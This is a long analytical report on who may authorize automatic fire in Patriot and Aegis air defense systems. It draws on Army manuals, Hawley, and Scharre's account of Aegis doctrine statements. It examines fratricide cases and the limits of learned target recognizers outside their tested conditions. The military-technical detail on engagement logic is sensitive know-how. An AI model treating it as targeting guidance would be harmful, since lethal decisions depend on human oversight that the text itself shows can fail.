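# Who may authorize automatic engagement modes, and under what operating conditions

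## Automatic engagement modes and the authority to switch them on

In an automatic engagement mode, a weapon system fires at targets that meet its criteria unless a human stops it. Two American air defense systems have had such a mode for decades: Patriot, a truck-mounted missile system that the U.S. Army uses against aircraft and ballistic missiles, and Aegis, the combat system aboard U.S. Navy cruisers and destroyers. Both also have slower modes in which nothing launches until a person orders it. The automatic modes exist because some attacks leave too little time for a person to approve every shot. Someone must therefore decide who may authorize these modes and when.

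Armed forces often reserve the decision to switch on an automatic engagement mode for a commander above the crew. This matters more now that designers build weapons that use machine learning to recognize targets, because such software can fail badly outside the conditions in which its makers tested it. A senior commander with this authority might keep those weapons within tested conditions, but whether that would work depends on how an engagement unfolds and exactly which decisions the commander reserves.

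### One engagement, step by step

A Patriot battery has a radar, up to eight launchers and a truck-mounted control shelter. *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019) describes a crew of three in the shelter: a tactical control officer and an assistant, who work the consoles, and a communications operator.

The engagement begins when the radar detects an object in the sector of sky it is searching. It then starts a track, a record of the object's successive positions. The crew did most of its work on this step beforehand, by entering the surveillance areas, priorities and launch zones into the computer.

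The next step is classification, which determines what kind of object a track is. The U.S. Army's field manual on air and missile defense (2020) gives the example of classifying a track as a cruise missile. An error at this step carries into every later one. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes how Patriot units in the 2003 invasion of Iraq shot down a British Tornado misclassified as a radar-homing missile and a U.S. Navy F/A-18 misclassified as a ballistic missile.

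The next step is to identify the object as friendly or hostile, and a person can contribute a good deal to this in either mode. In the U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997), the operator's options include sending an electronic friend-or-foe query, calling up the flight path, assigning an identity by hand and dropping the track. People can also use information the radar cannot provide, such as a report that friendly aircraft are returning.

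The computer then predicts what the object threatens and when it will arrive, and pairs it with a launcher. In semiautomatic mode, the system then waits for the operator to order the engagement, while in automatic mode it launches unless the operator intervenes. A single control on the 1997 console selects the mode.

After launch the modes look alike again. The computer steers the missile toward the target until the missile's own seeker picks it up, and the crew can still try to call the shot off. The 1997 console has three controls for blocking the engagement of an individual target, and only the first of them can stop a missile that has already left the launcher:

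- "Hold fire" stops the engagement and sends a destruct command to any missile already in flight.
- "Cease fire" stops further launches but lets missiles in flight carry on.
- "Engage hold" forbids automatic launches against one chosen target.

Engage hold applies only in automatic mode. Its main purpose, according to the U.S. Army in 2020, is to prevent a second launch at a target already under attack. It is therefore partly a way to save missiles, but it also lets a crew exclude a single doubtful track from automatic engagement.

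The two modes therefore differ at only one of six steps, but that difference changes the crew's job a lot. In semiautomatic mode, nothing launches if the operator is distracted or unsure, so a real attacker may get through. In automatic mode, the same distraction ends in a launch, which is right only if the track is hostile. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had followed Patriot for more than 35 years, treats this as a change in kind, from working "in the loop" to supervising "on the loop." The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) applies the same labels to the Pentagon's categories. A human in the loop selects the targets, while a human on the loop can monitor and halt the weapon's engagements.

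### Who may order a shot, and who may choose the mode

Engagement authority is the right to order an attack on a particular target. Mode authority is the right to decide that a system may operate in automatic mode. Both concern permission to fire, but they can be held at different echelons, or levels of command. In Army air defense, a battery answers to a battalion and a battalion usually answers to a brigade, while control of firing extends up to an area air defense commander for the whole theater.

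Engagement authority moves up and down this ladder quite freely. Under the U.S. Army manual of 2020, for example, commanders may delegate it to the leader of a single Avenger team, which operates one short-range missile vehicle, when an air battle intensifies. Mode authority need not be delegated with it. A theater commander could let battery crews order shots one at a time and still forbid them to let the system fire automatically.

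When a commander permits automatic mode, that permission covers in advance every track that will meet the criteria, so nobody authorizes each shot individually. People can therefore cause a launch without intending to. According to Hawley, before the F/A-18 was hit, a battalion officer ordered launchers from standby to ready, meaning only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired.

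Weapons control status also affects what an automatic mode will do. It is a standing order on how certain a unit must be of a target's identity before it fires. If an aircraft has given no friendly code and done nothing hostile, a unit may fire at it under "weapons free" because nobody has positively identified it as friendly. Under "weapons tight," the normal status, the unit may not fire because nobody has identified the aircraft as hostile. Under "weapons hold," the unit may fire only in self-defense or on a formal order. The status and the mode are separate settings, so a battery can be in automatic mode under a strict status or in semiautomatic mode under a loose one.

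Rules of engagement are the wider directives on when forces may start or continue fighting. They generally allow a unit to treat a ballistic missile as hostile based on its trajectory alone, because its flight path is so distinctive. For an aircraft, the criteria may instead be an attack posture or a missing friendly code.

In the Army's usage, "autonomous operations" means that a fire unit has lost all communication with higher headquarters and its commander must decide alone, not that the weapon fires without a human order. A person can still order every shot during autonomous operations, and a battery under tight central control can have its engagement switch on automatic.

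These definitions come from public manuals, and the public record has limits. The 2020 manual takes many of them from a joint publication that the services have since replaced. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* dates the new edition to April 6, 2023. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air and Missile Defense* (2023), which contains the services' current shared procedures, has appendices on a classified network.

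### What changes when the recognizer is learned

A learned recognizer is software that classifies targets using patterns learned from training data rather than rules written by engineers. Much of the public research uses radar images of ground vehicles. A survey of that field, *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), splits the task into detection and then classification, and lists unseen imaging conditions, new target types and electronic jamming among the things a useful recognizer has to handle.

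The validated envelope is the set of operating conditions in which tests have shown that the recognizer meets its required error rates. A small example comes from MSTAR, a standard collection of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. As *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) sets out, the standard test trains the software on images taken looking down at 17 degrees and tests it at 15 degrees. Harder tests use 30 and 45 degrees. A recognizer that has passed only the standard test has an envelope of roughly this shape: these ten vehicles, seen from about this angle. (The full envelope would have many more dimensions.)

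An error rate from such a test is an average over the conditions in the test. Suppose conditions of type $i$ turn up with frequency $w_i$ and the recognizer's error rate in them is $e_i$. Then the overall error rate is

$$e = \sum_i w_i e_i$$

If a condition never appeared in the test, the measured average does not reflect its error rate, whatever that rate is. The condition may still occur fairly often in the field.

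In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026), a network correctly classified 96.8% of radar images from the scenes it had trained on, but only 22.8% of images from new scenes. If one in ten of the images classified by a weapon using that network came from new scenes, its overall error rate would rise from 3.2% to 10.6%. If half did, the error rate would be about 40%. Testing the network on another 10,000 images from the familiar scenes would measure the 3.2% error rate to within about a third of a percentage point, but would not measure the 77.2% error rate on new scenes.

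At least part of the cause is that the network had learned the background along with the target, which helped on familiar ground but caused errors on new ground. When the experimenters blanked out the vehicle in the MSTAR images and left only a thin frame of surrounding ground, the network still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, about seven times the rate expected by chance.

Testing a recognizer inside the envelope gives some information about how it will perform outside it. Across many kinds of model, those that score better on familiar data tend to score better on unfamiliar data too, which helps when choosing between two recognizers. But the pattern is unreliable. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which studied data pooled from different sources and not weapons, found that accuracy on the worst-served group in familiar data did not predict worst-group accuracy after a shift, but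 the size of the shift predicted it well. If that holds for targeting, a commander would learn more from how far conditions have moved than from the recognizer's test score.

### The rule under examination

The proposal is to borrow the device of reserved authority and tie it to the envelope. Stated exactly:

A commander at echelon E reserves the authority to switch on automatic engagement modes. This authority passes to a lower echelon while conditions C1 to Cn are all met, and returns to E when any of them fails.

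In a hypothetical case, a brigade has armed drones that recognize vehicles in radar images. The brigade commander withholds mode authority but lets company commanders use automatic mode while the radar points down at 15 to 17 degrees (C1), the terrain is of a type included in testing (C2), and intelligence reports no vehicle types beyond the ten in the library (C3). If a company moves from farmland into a town, and testing did not include towns like it, the company loses this permission because C2 is no longer met.

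Outside the envelope, the right to authorize automatic mode reverts to the brigade commander, who may still allow it in the town, presumably after weighing the risk. This change in authority does not itself turn automatic mode off. Unless the company commander turns it off, or the designers have made it turn off by itself, the drones will keep firing in automatic mode without anyone's permission.

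The rule needs conditions that people can state, someone who can observe them, an authorizer who can judge them, and enough time. Manuals, combat, experiments, recognizer tests and calculations each provide evidence about at least one of these requirements.

Some conditions, such as a look-down angle, are easy to state as numbers. "Ground of a kind that appeared in testing" is much harder to state, and the MSTAR result suggests why it matters. The standard test defines its conditions by vehicle type and angle, but the network also relied on the clutter around the vehicle. A list of conditions C1 to Cn protects only against the changes that its writers thought of.

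Whatever observes the conditions can be called a condition monitor, and it may be a person, a procedure or a program. A program that watches the recognizer's own output may be inexpensive, but it may also overstate how well the recognizer is performing. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that one family of estimates drawn from a detector's output tends to overstate its real performance under distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the training data. The paper also proposes a corrected estimate that compares the output with the mix of labels in the training data, so the problem may be partly fixable.

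Human monitors also have difficulties, starting with knowing what the system is doing. Drzymala and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers and asked them to rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked highest, with a mean score of 6.9 out of 8. Losing track of the system's mode ranked fifth, at 4.3. Some soldiers dismissed this problem because training covers it, while others ranked it high because it could lead to fratricide, an attack on one's own side. These are opinions from a small group, so the ranking is weak evidence. Still, a crew that has lost track of the system's mode is unlikely to hand the authority back on time.

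The authorizer has to know what the tests found. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests of Patriot before 2003 had shown that its automated logic misclassified tracks, but this information never made it into operator training, tactics or unit procedures. A brigade commander who has never seen the recognizer's results on new ground is no better able to judge C2 than the company commander.

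When a condition fails, someone must notice and take the system out of automatic mode before the next wrong launch. If the unit then needs automatic mode to survive, echelon E must also receive a report and return a decision before the next attack. The rule helps by moving the slow decision ahead of the fighting, when commanders have hours or days, because, as Hawley observes, ballistic missile engagements often run too fast for a higher headquarters to authorize each one. If a condition fails in the middle of an attack, headquarters may again have too little time to decide.

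### How far Patriot and Aegis can serve as evidence

The automatic modes in service on Patriot and Aegis grew from engineered rules. Aegis uses if-then statements that people enter into the combat system. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that Patriot's automatic engagement logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-missile system. Applying either system's record to recognizers trained on data is therefore an inference.

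The inference seems stronger for three of the four requirements. Whether test results reach commanders, whether crews know which mode their system is in, and whether a message gets up the chain of command in time depend little on how the software classifies a track. The inference seems weaker for the requirement to state the conditions, because an engineer can read a written rule and work out which tracks would satisfy it, but nobody can yet do that reliably with a large trained network.

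Written rules, too, can be used outside the conditions they were designed for. Safeguard's logic was meant for a nuclear salvo at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would be an enemy warhead. Patriot works lower down, in airspace full of friendly and ambiguous traffic, and Hawley found its automatic mode "brittle" there, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or unclear situations. He adds that the mode is mostly all-or-none, with few points at which a crew can adjust the logic as it runs. A commander who doubts the automatic mode can therefore decide little except whether to allow it.

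## What Army manuals say about who may put Patriot in automatic mode

The Army's public manuals leave the choice between automatic and semiautomatic mode to the battery's crew, who follow a written local procedure. The passages on engagement modes do not reserve this choice to a senior commander, though unpublished documents may well do so. Senior commanders have another way to stop automatic fire, which has almost the same effect as reserving the choice.

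### The crew and its procedure

The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) has the plainest statement. It says that the operators in the battery's control station select the mode "according to the TSOP," the tactical standing operating procedure, which is a unit's own rulebook for field operations. The Army at first restricted the manual to government agencies and cleared it for public release in 1994, which probably explains why it covers consoles and settings in more detail than the later public texts.

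Two fairly junior soldiers work at the consoles. An enlisted operator starts and monitors engagements. The tactical control officer, a platoon leader or assistant platoon leader, makes sure the battery does not engage friendly aircraft. Both can reach the controls, but the TSOP determines what they may do with them.

Under the U.S. Army's *FM 44-85* (1997), the manual on Patriot battalion and battery operations, battalions develop their own TSOPs, which should cover command and control. The battery commander's packing list includes four TSOPs, one each for the theater, brigade, battalion and battery. The air defense brigade must make sure that the procedures of its Patriot units are compatible with those of its Hawk units, which operate an older and more mobile missile system, so that the two kinds of unit can fight together. This is the closest the manual's operations chapter comes to requiring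 a review by higher headquarters, and the passage does not mention engagement modes.

A rule about automatic mode could therefore be in any of four documents. If a theater's procedure forbade automatic fire at aircraft, every battery in that theater would presumably have to comply, but nobody could learn of the ban from the manual.

The manual's chapters on planning and operations name no officer who approves automatic mode, although the manual does name approvers for other actions. The joint force air component commander, who runs the theater's air operations, must approve long-range shots at enemy aircraft. A battery commander can authorize moving a working part from one broken machine to another, and a battalion commander can authorize stripping equipment that is due for disposal. This contrast suggests that the Army thought of the mode as a matter of technique rather than a command decision.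 But the evidence is weak, because a companion volume that was still unpublished was to cover tactical software, and a secret one covers the technical details of missile defense.

Later public texts add little on this point. *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of the Army's 2000 reference handbook FM 44-100-2, describes an engagement from detection to intercept without mentioning the two modes. The delegation rules in the Army's 2020 field manual cover engagement authority, which is a different permission. Part of the services' 2023 procedures is classified, so current practice on the mode could differ a lot from the 1987 wording without any public sign.

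### The chain above the battery

The battalion's information and coordination central is the next level above the battery. It is a truck-mounted shelter much like the battery's own, but with no radar attached. A tactical director and an assistant work its consoles and control up to six Patriot batteries. The battalion answers to the brigade's operations center, which connects to an Air Force control and reporting center. The air component commander and the area air defense commander are at the top, and the same officer often holds both posts.

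According to the U.S. Army's 1997 manual, the air component commander controls Patriot in two ways. Procedural control relies on rules issued in advance, including rules of engagement, weapons control status, criteria for self-defense and orders about the use of airspace. Positive control relies on live orders, which the control and reporting center sends by voice or data link. Patriot units can expect tight central control while friendly air forces dominate the sky, because fratricide is then the main worry. If those forces lose air superiority, live control becomes harder to maintain and units have to rely more on procedural control.

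Control of engagements does not always follow the Army's chain of command. In Europe at that time, the Air Force's central region, rather than the brigade, controlled the Army's longer-range air defenses. The brigade that checked a battalion's procedures was therefore not necessarily the headquarters that controlled its engagements. Anyone who wanted to reserve authority over automatic mode to the "brigade" would have to specify whether they meant the chain of command or the chain that controlled engagements.

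How much each level decides depends on the method of control. The Army distinguishes three:

| Method of control | Who starts an engagement | What the next level up does | What automatic mode adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | The higher headquarters, target by target | Orders or approves each engagement | The battalion's computer can order engagements by batteries that are also in automatic mode |
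| Decentralized | The lower unit, within standing rules | Watches, and steps in to forbid a shot or assign a target | The battery's computer works through its own list of targets |
| Autonomous | The unit's own commander | Nothing, because contact has failed | The same, with nobody above to intervene |

The method of control can differ from one level of command to the next. For example, a brigade may use decentralized control over a battalion while the battalion uses centralized control over its own batteries.

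The top row of the table depends on a condition in the 1987 manual, which let the battalion engage targets automatically only if the battery was both under centralized control and in automatic mode. In semiautomatic mode, the battalion's assistant pressed a button to order an engagement, and the battery operator received an alert, acknowledged it and pressed another button. A battery crew that stayed in semiautomatic mode therefore blocked automatic fire by the battalion. This is nearly the opposite of reserving the decision for a higher echelon, since the lowest echelon had to opt in.

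Higher headquarters had a different lever. It directed the weapons control status, and the battalion could send a new status to any battery by data link, which the battery's computer accepted automatically. In the 1987 software, the status determined which targets the automatic mode could engage:

- The system never engaged tracks identified as friends.
- It engaged unknown tracks automatically only under weapons free.
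- It engaged hostile tracks automatically under weapons free or weapons tight.
- Under weapons hold it engaged nothing automatically, although the crew could still engage a hostile track by hand.

A headquarters could therefore stop automatic fire by ordering weapons hold, without anyone changing the mode. It could also order weapons hold for only part of a battery's sector, such as around refueling areas and fighter patrols, and keep most of the sector under weapons tight.

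In effect, this reserves automatic fire according to location, and the computer enforces the restriction. The enforcement is imperfect because the battery's console also had switches for all three statuses, so a crew could physically change the setting without the authority to do so. The 1987 text describes a weapon for shooting down aircraft and does not establish whether weapons hold had the same effect on ballistic missile engagements, which came with later upgrades.

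### When communications fail

According to both the 1987 manual and *Patriot Air Defense System*, the battalion can link directly to the Air Force if the brigade's center goes out of action. It cannot take data-link orders from two higher headquarters at once because, as the U.S. Army explained in 1987, the software cannot determine whose commands to accept.

Losing the battalion's center to jamming, enemy attack or a move to a new site is more serious. The batteries can then exchange tracks, engagement decisions and weapon assignments directly with one another, which keeps their fire somewhat coordinated. But according to the 2000 handbook, batteries can use only Patriot's internal data format, so a battery that has lost its battalion would presumably need voice radio or a relay through another battalion to reach higher command.

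The 1987 passages on these fallbacks concern data flow and contain no instruction to leave automatic mode. Unless the TSOP covers the case, a battery in automatic mode when the link drops will probably stay in that mode.

This complicates any rule that returns authority to a senior echelon when a condition fails. If the failed condition is the communications link, the crew cannot reach whoever now holds the authority. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand whether the rule's default is for a crew that loses contact to stay in automatic or switch to semiautomatic.

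The 1997 manual also allows planners to send batteries ahead without their battalion's coordination center when the task is missile defense. Three large transport aircraft could carry a control station, a radar, a power plant and two launchers with eight missiles. The same manual recommends automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first battery to arrive could rely most on automation and have the least supervision from its battalion.

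### How automatic mode became normal

The history comes mostly from Hawley, who worked on development studies for Patriot from the late 1970s until the Army fielded it in January 1984. The automatic logic came from Safeguard, the first operational American anti-missile system, which the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s and then gave up under an arms control treaty with the Soviet Union. Once Safeguard's crew had permission to begin, the computer ran most of the battle. Patriot inherited this logic partly because it was available and partly because some Cold War situations might have called for it.

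Some people in the Army wanted automatic to be Patriot's standard mode, but early studies suggested its logic was too brittle for that, at least against conventional aircraft. According to Hawley, the guidance on tactical use when Patriot entered service was not to use automatic mode. If so, the Army had withheld the mode from every echelon in the field. Hawley mentions no conditions for lifting the ban.

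The 1987 manual does not fit this account well. Three years after fielding Patriot, the Army called automatic the "preferred engagement mode," citing the expected intensity of future conflicts, in which it had attacks by aircraft in mind. Hawley was writing about three decades later and does not name the document that contained the early guidance. The manual is firmer evidence of official doctrine in 1987, but it doesn't establish what crews actually did. Perhaps the guidance changed between 1984 and 1987, or perhaps "preferred" referred to a mass Soviet air attack, while units spent their ordinary duty in semiautomatic mode. In either case, it is too simple to say that the Army distrusted automatic mode until it used it in war.

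That war was Desert Storm, the 1991 campaign against Iraq. Upgrades that began in 1988 had given Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles, and crews used automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scuds. Hawley regards this as unavoidable, because semiautomatic mode gave crews too little help with such fast, complicated engagements. The trouble came afterward, when the Army took the campaign as proof of the system's worth (analysts still dispute how many Scuds it stopped) and came to rely on automatic mode. Anecdotal reports of near-fratricides caused by misclassified tracks did not change the policy.

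In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about the risks of automated command and control. He made the same case to the people who developed the system and its training, but did not persuade them. The Army also cut training and staffed its crews with less experienced soldiers. Parts of Hawley's account rest on memory, and he has an interest in showing that the early warnings were right. But the 1997 manual confirms that the Army came to recommend automatic mode against ballistic missiles.

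Apparent success in combat against one kind of target, the Scud missile, seems to have led to wider use of automatic mode. Even a few hundred Scud engagements over Saudi Arabia and Israel would provide very little evidence of how often the system mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile in crowded airspace.

### Missiles automatically, aircraft by order

The U.S. Army's 1997 guideline advises the battalion's operations officer to fight "in the automatic TBM [tactical ballistic missile] engagement mode." The reason given is that the operator has very little time to decide once the system has classified a target as a ballistic missile. Under the same chapter, if a battalion's only mission is missile defense, its batteries engage aircraft only as higher authority directs, and only if this does not distract from killing missiles.

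One battery might need both rules because its targets move at very different speeds. In the 1987 software, automatic mode had an adjustable delay of 0 to 30 seconds, during which a target stayed on the operator's list before the system could fire. In 30 seconds, an aircraft flying at 250 meters per second covers 7.5 kilometers, while a ballistic missile descending at 1,500 meters per second covers 45 (both speeds are round numbers for illustration). The 1997 manual advises placing batteries within 20 kilometers of whatever they defend against missiles, a distance the missile would cross in about 13 seconds. A delay that matters little against the aircraft could therefore use up most of the time available to engage the missile.

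A ballistic missile is also easier to identify than an aircraft, because its trajectory is usually enough to identify it. Firing at a ballistic missile that doesn't exist usually just wastes an interceptor, while mistakenly firing at an aircraft may kill its crew.

The split is therefore a very simple condition on the mode, in the sense used earlier. It allows automatic fire if the target is a ballistic missile.

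The rule's weak point is that Patriot's own software decides whether a track is a ballistic missile, so a classification error also makes the condition for automatic fire appear to hold. If the system mistakes an aircraft for a ballistic missile, it applies the fast rule instead of the cautious one, just when caution would help. False tracks are also dangerous. Hawley reports that in 2003 radar interference produced a ballistic missile track where there was no missile, and the interceptor fired at that track homed in on the F/A-18 instead. A launch warning from a separate sensor would be a more independent check. *Patriot Air Defense System* says that the battalion's center received early warning from outside by 2000, but the public passages on engagement do not require such a warning before automatic fire.

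A weapon would have the same problem if its rule were "automatic against tanks only" and it used a learned recognizer to identify tanks.

### Conditions other than the type of target

Raid size appears only as a general reason to use automatic mode. The 1987 manual recommends automatic mode because of the intensity of future conflicts, but gives no number of targets above which a crew should switch. Hawley, who does not oppose automatic mode as such, thinks a large salvo of ballistic missiles clearly requires it, because operators who insisted on handling each target would be overwhelmed. Hawley also gives no threshold.

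The manuals explicitly address air traffic in their advice on weapons control status. In 1987, the U.S. Army recommended weapons hold as the general setting, with few or no exceptions, when friendly aircraft needed the greatest protection. It recommended weapons tight when enemy aircraft were scarce and friendly aircraft still needed a high degree of protection. Because the status limits what the automatic mode may engage, this advice indirectly sets a condition on automatic fire.

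The software also had three sets of weights for identifying aircraft, one each for peacetime, heightened alert and war. It added points for friendly signs, such as flying in a safe corridor, and subtracted points for hostile ones. The crew or the battalion could change the set as the situation changed. Here a published condition, the level of hostilities, governs how the software identifies aircraft, but not which mode Patriot is in.

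The 1987 design seems weakest in how it handled equipment status. The system ran a final electronic friend-or-foe check just before launch, and a valid coded reply canceled the engagement. If the equipment for this check was unavailable, the system skipped the check and continued the engagement. Under a conditional rule of the kind examined here, the loss of an identification sensor would be an obvious reason to suspend automatic fire at aircraft. The system did apply limits based on missile stocks, which could rule out automatic shots at less important threats, so its designers were able to build in a condition based on equipment.

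Hawley wrote in 2017 that systems such as Patriot had operated for about 20 years under a mandate for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. In practice, people treated the mandate as satisfied if someone was sitting at the console. That standard did not specify when the person should let the system fire.

These settings complicate Hawley's description of the automatic mode as mostly "all-or-none." On paper, a crew or battalion in 1987 could lengthen the operator's review time, put parts of the sky under weapons hold, change the identification weights, reorder the list of defended sites or exclude a single track.

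Hawley's complaint, however, is about control during the engagement, where it is more convincing. Several of the settings require an operator to call up a menu and enter values, which is hardly practical in the last seconds before a launch. Many of them also apply to aircraft and would do little about a false ballistic missile track. The choices are mostly useful beforehand, when the battalion's operations officer prepares the data that the battalion and its batteries load into their computers. A crew that switches to automatic mode therefore accepts decisions largely made already at battalion. If a senior commander reserved only the authority to make that switch, the battalion could still change those decisions without new permission. For example, it could move from weapons tight to weapons free, and the same authorization would then cover unknown aircraft as well as hostile ones.

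## How Aegis ships write engagement rules into software and who approves them

On an Aegis ship, one officer approves both the rules for automatic fire and the decision to switch it on. The crew writes the rules as doctrine statements, which are if-then instructions that tell the combat system how to handle tracks with certain features. Public sources point to the ship's captain as the approving officer, and none of them describes a commander above the ship who must agree to a statement. ("Captain" here means the officer in command, who on a destroyer usually holds the lower rank of commander.)

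### How a doctrine statement works

The statements run on a computer called Command and Decision, which the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes as the core of the combat system. The ship's radar can track more than 100 targets at once. Each track has measured values, such as speed, altitude, range and bearing, and an identity, such as friend, unknown or hostile. The computer compares every track with the conditions in each active statement, and if a track meets all of them, it carries out the action the statement specifies.

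Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, who then ran the Aegis missile defense program, said in CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue* (2021), a Washington think tank event, that crews use doctrine to identify tracks and control how consoles display them, as well as to fire weapons. One doctrine statement can therefore affect another. For example, if an identification statement labels anything flying steadily along an air route as neutral, and a weapons statement excludes neutral tracks, an attacker that follows the route would escape automatic fire even though the weapons statement contains no mistake.

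The conditions must be ones the ship can measure. Hyer, Johnston and Roe argued in *Combat System Effectiveness Modeling to Support the Development of Anti-Air Warfare Tactics* (1995) that it makes no sense to base doctrine on target characteristics that the ship's systems cannot measure, or on factors that nobody can reliably predict. A decision to engage may depend on a target's range, closing speed and heading. The pilot's purpose matters more than these, but the ship can only infer it.

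### From manual to Auto-Special

The most detailed public account of the weapons settings is Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018). Scharre, a defense analyst and former soldier, watched a crew demonstrate the settings in a simulator at the Navy's Aegis training center in Dahlgren, Virginia. There are four:

| Setting | What the computer does | What the crew must still do to fire |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks the target | Work out the firing solution (the data needed to launch and guide a missile), then fire |
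| Semi-Auto | Produces part of the firing solution | Finish the solution, decide and fire |
| Auto SM | Does more of the preparation | Take a deliberate action to fire |
| Auto-Special | Prepares and fires at every track that qualifies | Nothing, as long as the ship's firing switch allows launches |

Druggan distinguished the last two settings differently, describing Auto as taking an engagement up to the firing button and in some cases pressing it. Perhaps he was simplifying for a live audience, or the software had changed since Scharre's visit. The difference matters because an order that withholds "Auto-Special" by name might leave crews free to use another setting that can also fire by itself. It would be safer to withhold every setting in which a launch needs no human action.

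The manual shot in Scharre's demonstration took well under a minute. Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half. In Auto-Special, the missiles launched within a few seconds of the crew enabling the weapons. An expert crew recorded these times against one simulated target at a time, so they are probably close to the best that crews can do.

Captain Pete Galluch, who commanded the training center, told Scharre that in his view a ship facing one or two missiles may not need automatic fire if a manual shot takes less than a minute. He argued for automation because a watch of ten or twelve people can miss something when they may have to control fighters, fight patrol boats with guns and launch a helicopter while cruise missiles arrive from several directions.

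Crews group doctrine statements by how busy they expect to be. Non-saturation doctrine is for times when people can evaluate each threat carefully. Saturation doctrine is for attacks that could overwhelm them, and a crew can prepare a package of statements and activate it with one button. A captain can also apply different settings to different threats at once, such as Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which may give less warning. This resembles the Army's advice to let Patriot engage ballistic missiles automatically and aircraft by order, but on Aegis the captain can set the numbers that separate the two cases.

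### One invented statement and three tracks

The following statement is invented, and its round numbers do not come from any Navy document. A captain is sailing with a hostile coast to the east and approves this rule:

> If a track's speed is at least 500 knots, its altitude is at most 5,000 feet, its range is at most 20 nautical miles, its bearing is between 030 and 120 degrees, and its identity is unknown or hostile, then engage it in Auto-Special.

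Three tracks then appear:

| Condition | Track A: cruise missile | Track B: airliner | Track C: friendly fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at least 500 knots | 600 (met) | 300 (**not met**) | 520 (met) |
| Altitude at most 5,000 feet | 100 (met) | 4,000 (met) | 3,000 (met) |
| Range at most 20 nautical miles | 18 (met) | 15 (met) | 19 (met) |
| Bearing from 030 to 120 degrees | 060 (met) | 080 (met) | 070 (met) |
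| Identity unknown or hostile | Unknown (met) | Unknown (met) | Recorded as unknown (met) |
| Result | Qualifies | Does not qualify | Qualifies |

Track A is the case the captain had in mind. At 600 knots it covers 10 nautical miles a minute, so it will reach the ship in 108 seconds. If eight such missiles arrived together and the crew took a minute to deal with each in turn, the crew would fire at only one before the rest hit.

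Track B, the airliner, fails only the speed criterion, but that is enough to exclude it from the statement, and the crew must then work out what it is. The same criterion would exclude an attack drone flying at 100 knots, so a track that fails it may still be dangerous. The captain could write another statement for drones, but the numbers would be harder to choose. In *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025), a serving officer says that the drones launched from Yemen behave like airplanes, which may be friendly or hostile.

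Track C is a Navy fighter returning to its carrier, and it qualifies because its recorded identity is wrong. The fighter's friend-or-foe transponder might have failed. A former destroyer commander told Ziezulewicz that people or radar systems also sometimes swap the tracks of a drone and a friendly jet at a similar bearing and range. He added that during coordination between ships, someone can force an identity onto a track over Link 16, the military data link, even if others disagree. In each case, the computer applies the statement correctly, but to recorded data that no longer describe the aircraft.

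The other conditions give some protection against a wrong identity. The same officer said that an unknown track flying toward the carrier at 10,000 feet and 340 knots would make him think first of a friendly F/A-18. That aircraft would not meet the speed or altitude condition in the invented statement. Track C is in danger because it is flying lower and faster. Raising the minimum speed to 550 knots would exclude Track C, but would also exclude a missile flying at 540. The captain can see this tradeoff in the statement and decide which risk to take.

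### Who drafts, approves and activates

Drafting of a ship's doctrine statements starts months before a deployment. According to Scharre, a doctrine review board of the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis considers the expected missions, the intelligence and the region, then recommends statements to the captain, who approves them. A destroyer bound for the western Pacific may need different statements from one bound for the Persian Gulf, because Chinese and Iranian missiles differ. The crew also tests the statements together, since two rules that are sensible separately may have an unexpected effect when they overlap.

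Specialists ashore have some influence on engagement rules. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, where Hyer and colleagues worked, simulated attacks on ships to compare tactics. The results went to the fleet as tactical memoranda and notices that advised commanders on how to use their equipment. However, Scharre describes both establishing and activating weapons doctrine as the captain's sole responsibility.

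The captain can delegate activation to the tactical action officer, who leads the watch in the combat information center, the room from which the crew fights the ship. This delegation must be written into the ship's official orders. Activating a statement the crew has built and tested takes seconds, so there is little reason to leave it on as a precaution. Galluch was comfortable sailing for months with no doctrine active, as long as it was ready.

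A captain's battle orders are the natural place for such a delegation. *Battle Orders*, a teaching slide archived by the Federation of American Scientists, lists what these orders should contain "as a minimum," including the captain's philosophy for fighting the ship and the selection of equipment modes. According to its notes, captains should also use the orders to settle how much latitude the tactical action officer has to release weapons, and should include engagement criteria and preplanned responses for a sudden change from peace to combat.

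Engagement authority is the discretion to release weapons, while mode authority is permission to activate Auto-Special. A captain could let the tactical action officer order individual shots in self-defense but keep the decision to activate Auto-Special. The reverse is possible but less likely. The slide does not recommend how to divide the two authorities.

Battle orders are separate from what the Navy calls fighting doctrine, the large body of publications on how to fight a ship. According to a companion slide in the Federation of American Scientists' *Fighting Doctrine (Notebook)*, the basic guidance to captains is to take the initiative and "inform superiors of the results." Earlier guidance emphasized keeping superiors informed along the way. The current guidance covers fighting in general and doesn't mention Auto-Special, but a rule that captains must ask permission before activating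 a self-defense statement would be odd alongside it.

### Commanders above the ship

An aircraft carrier's escorts have an air defense commander above them. *Three Simulation Models of Naval Air Defense* says this officer coordinates the group's ships and aircraft in surveillance, identification, interception and engagement. Druggan said a cruiser's captain often has the job. A cruiser captain may therefore approve doctrine for their own ship while coordinating the air defense of the whole group.

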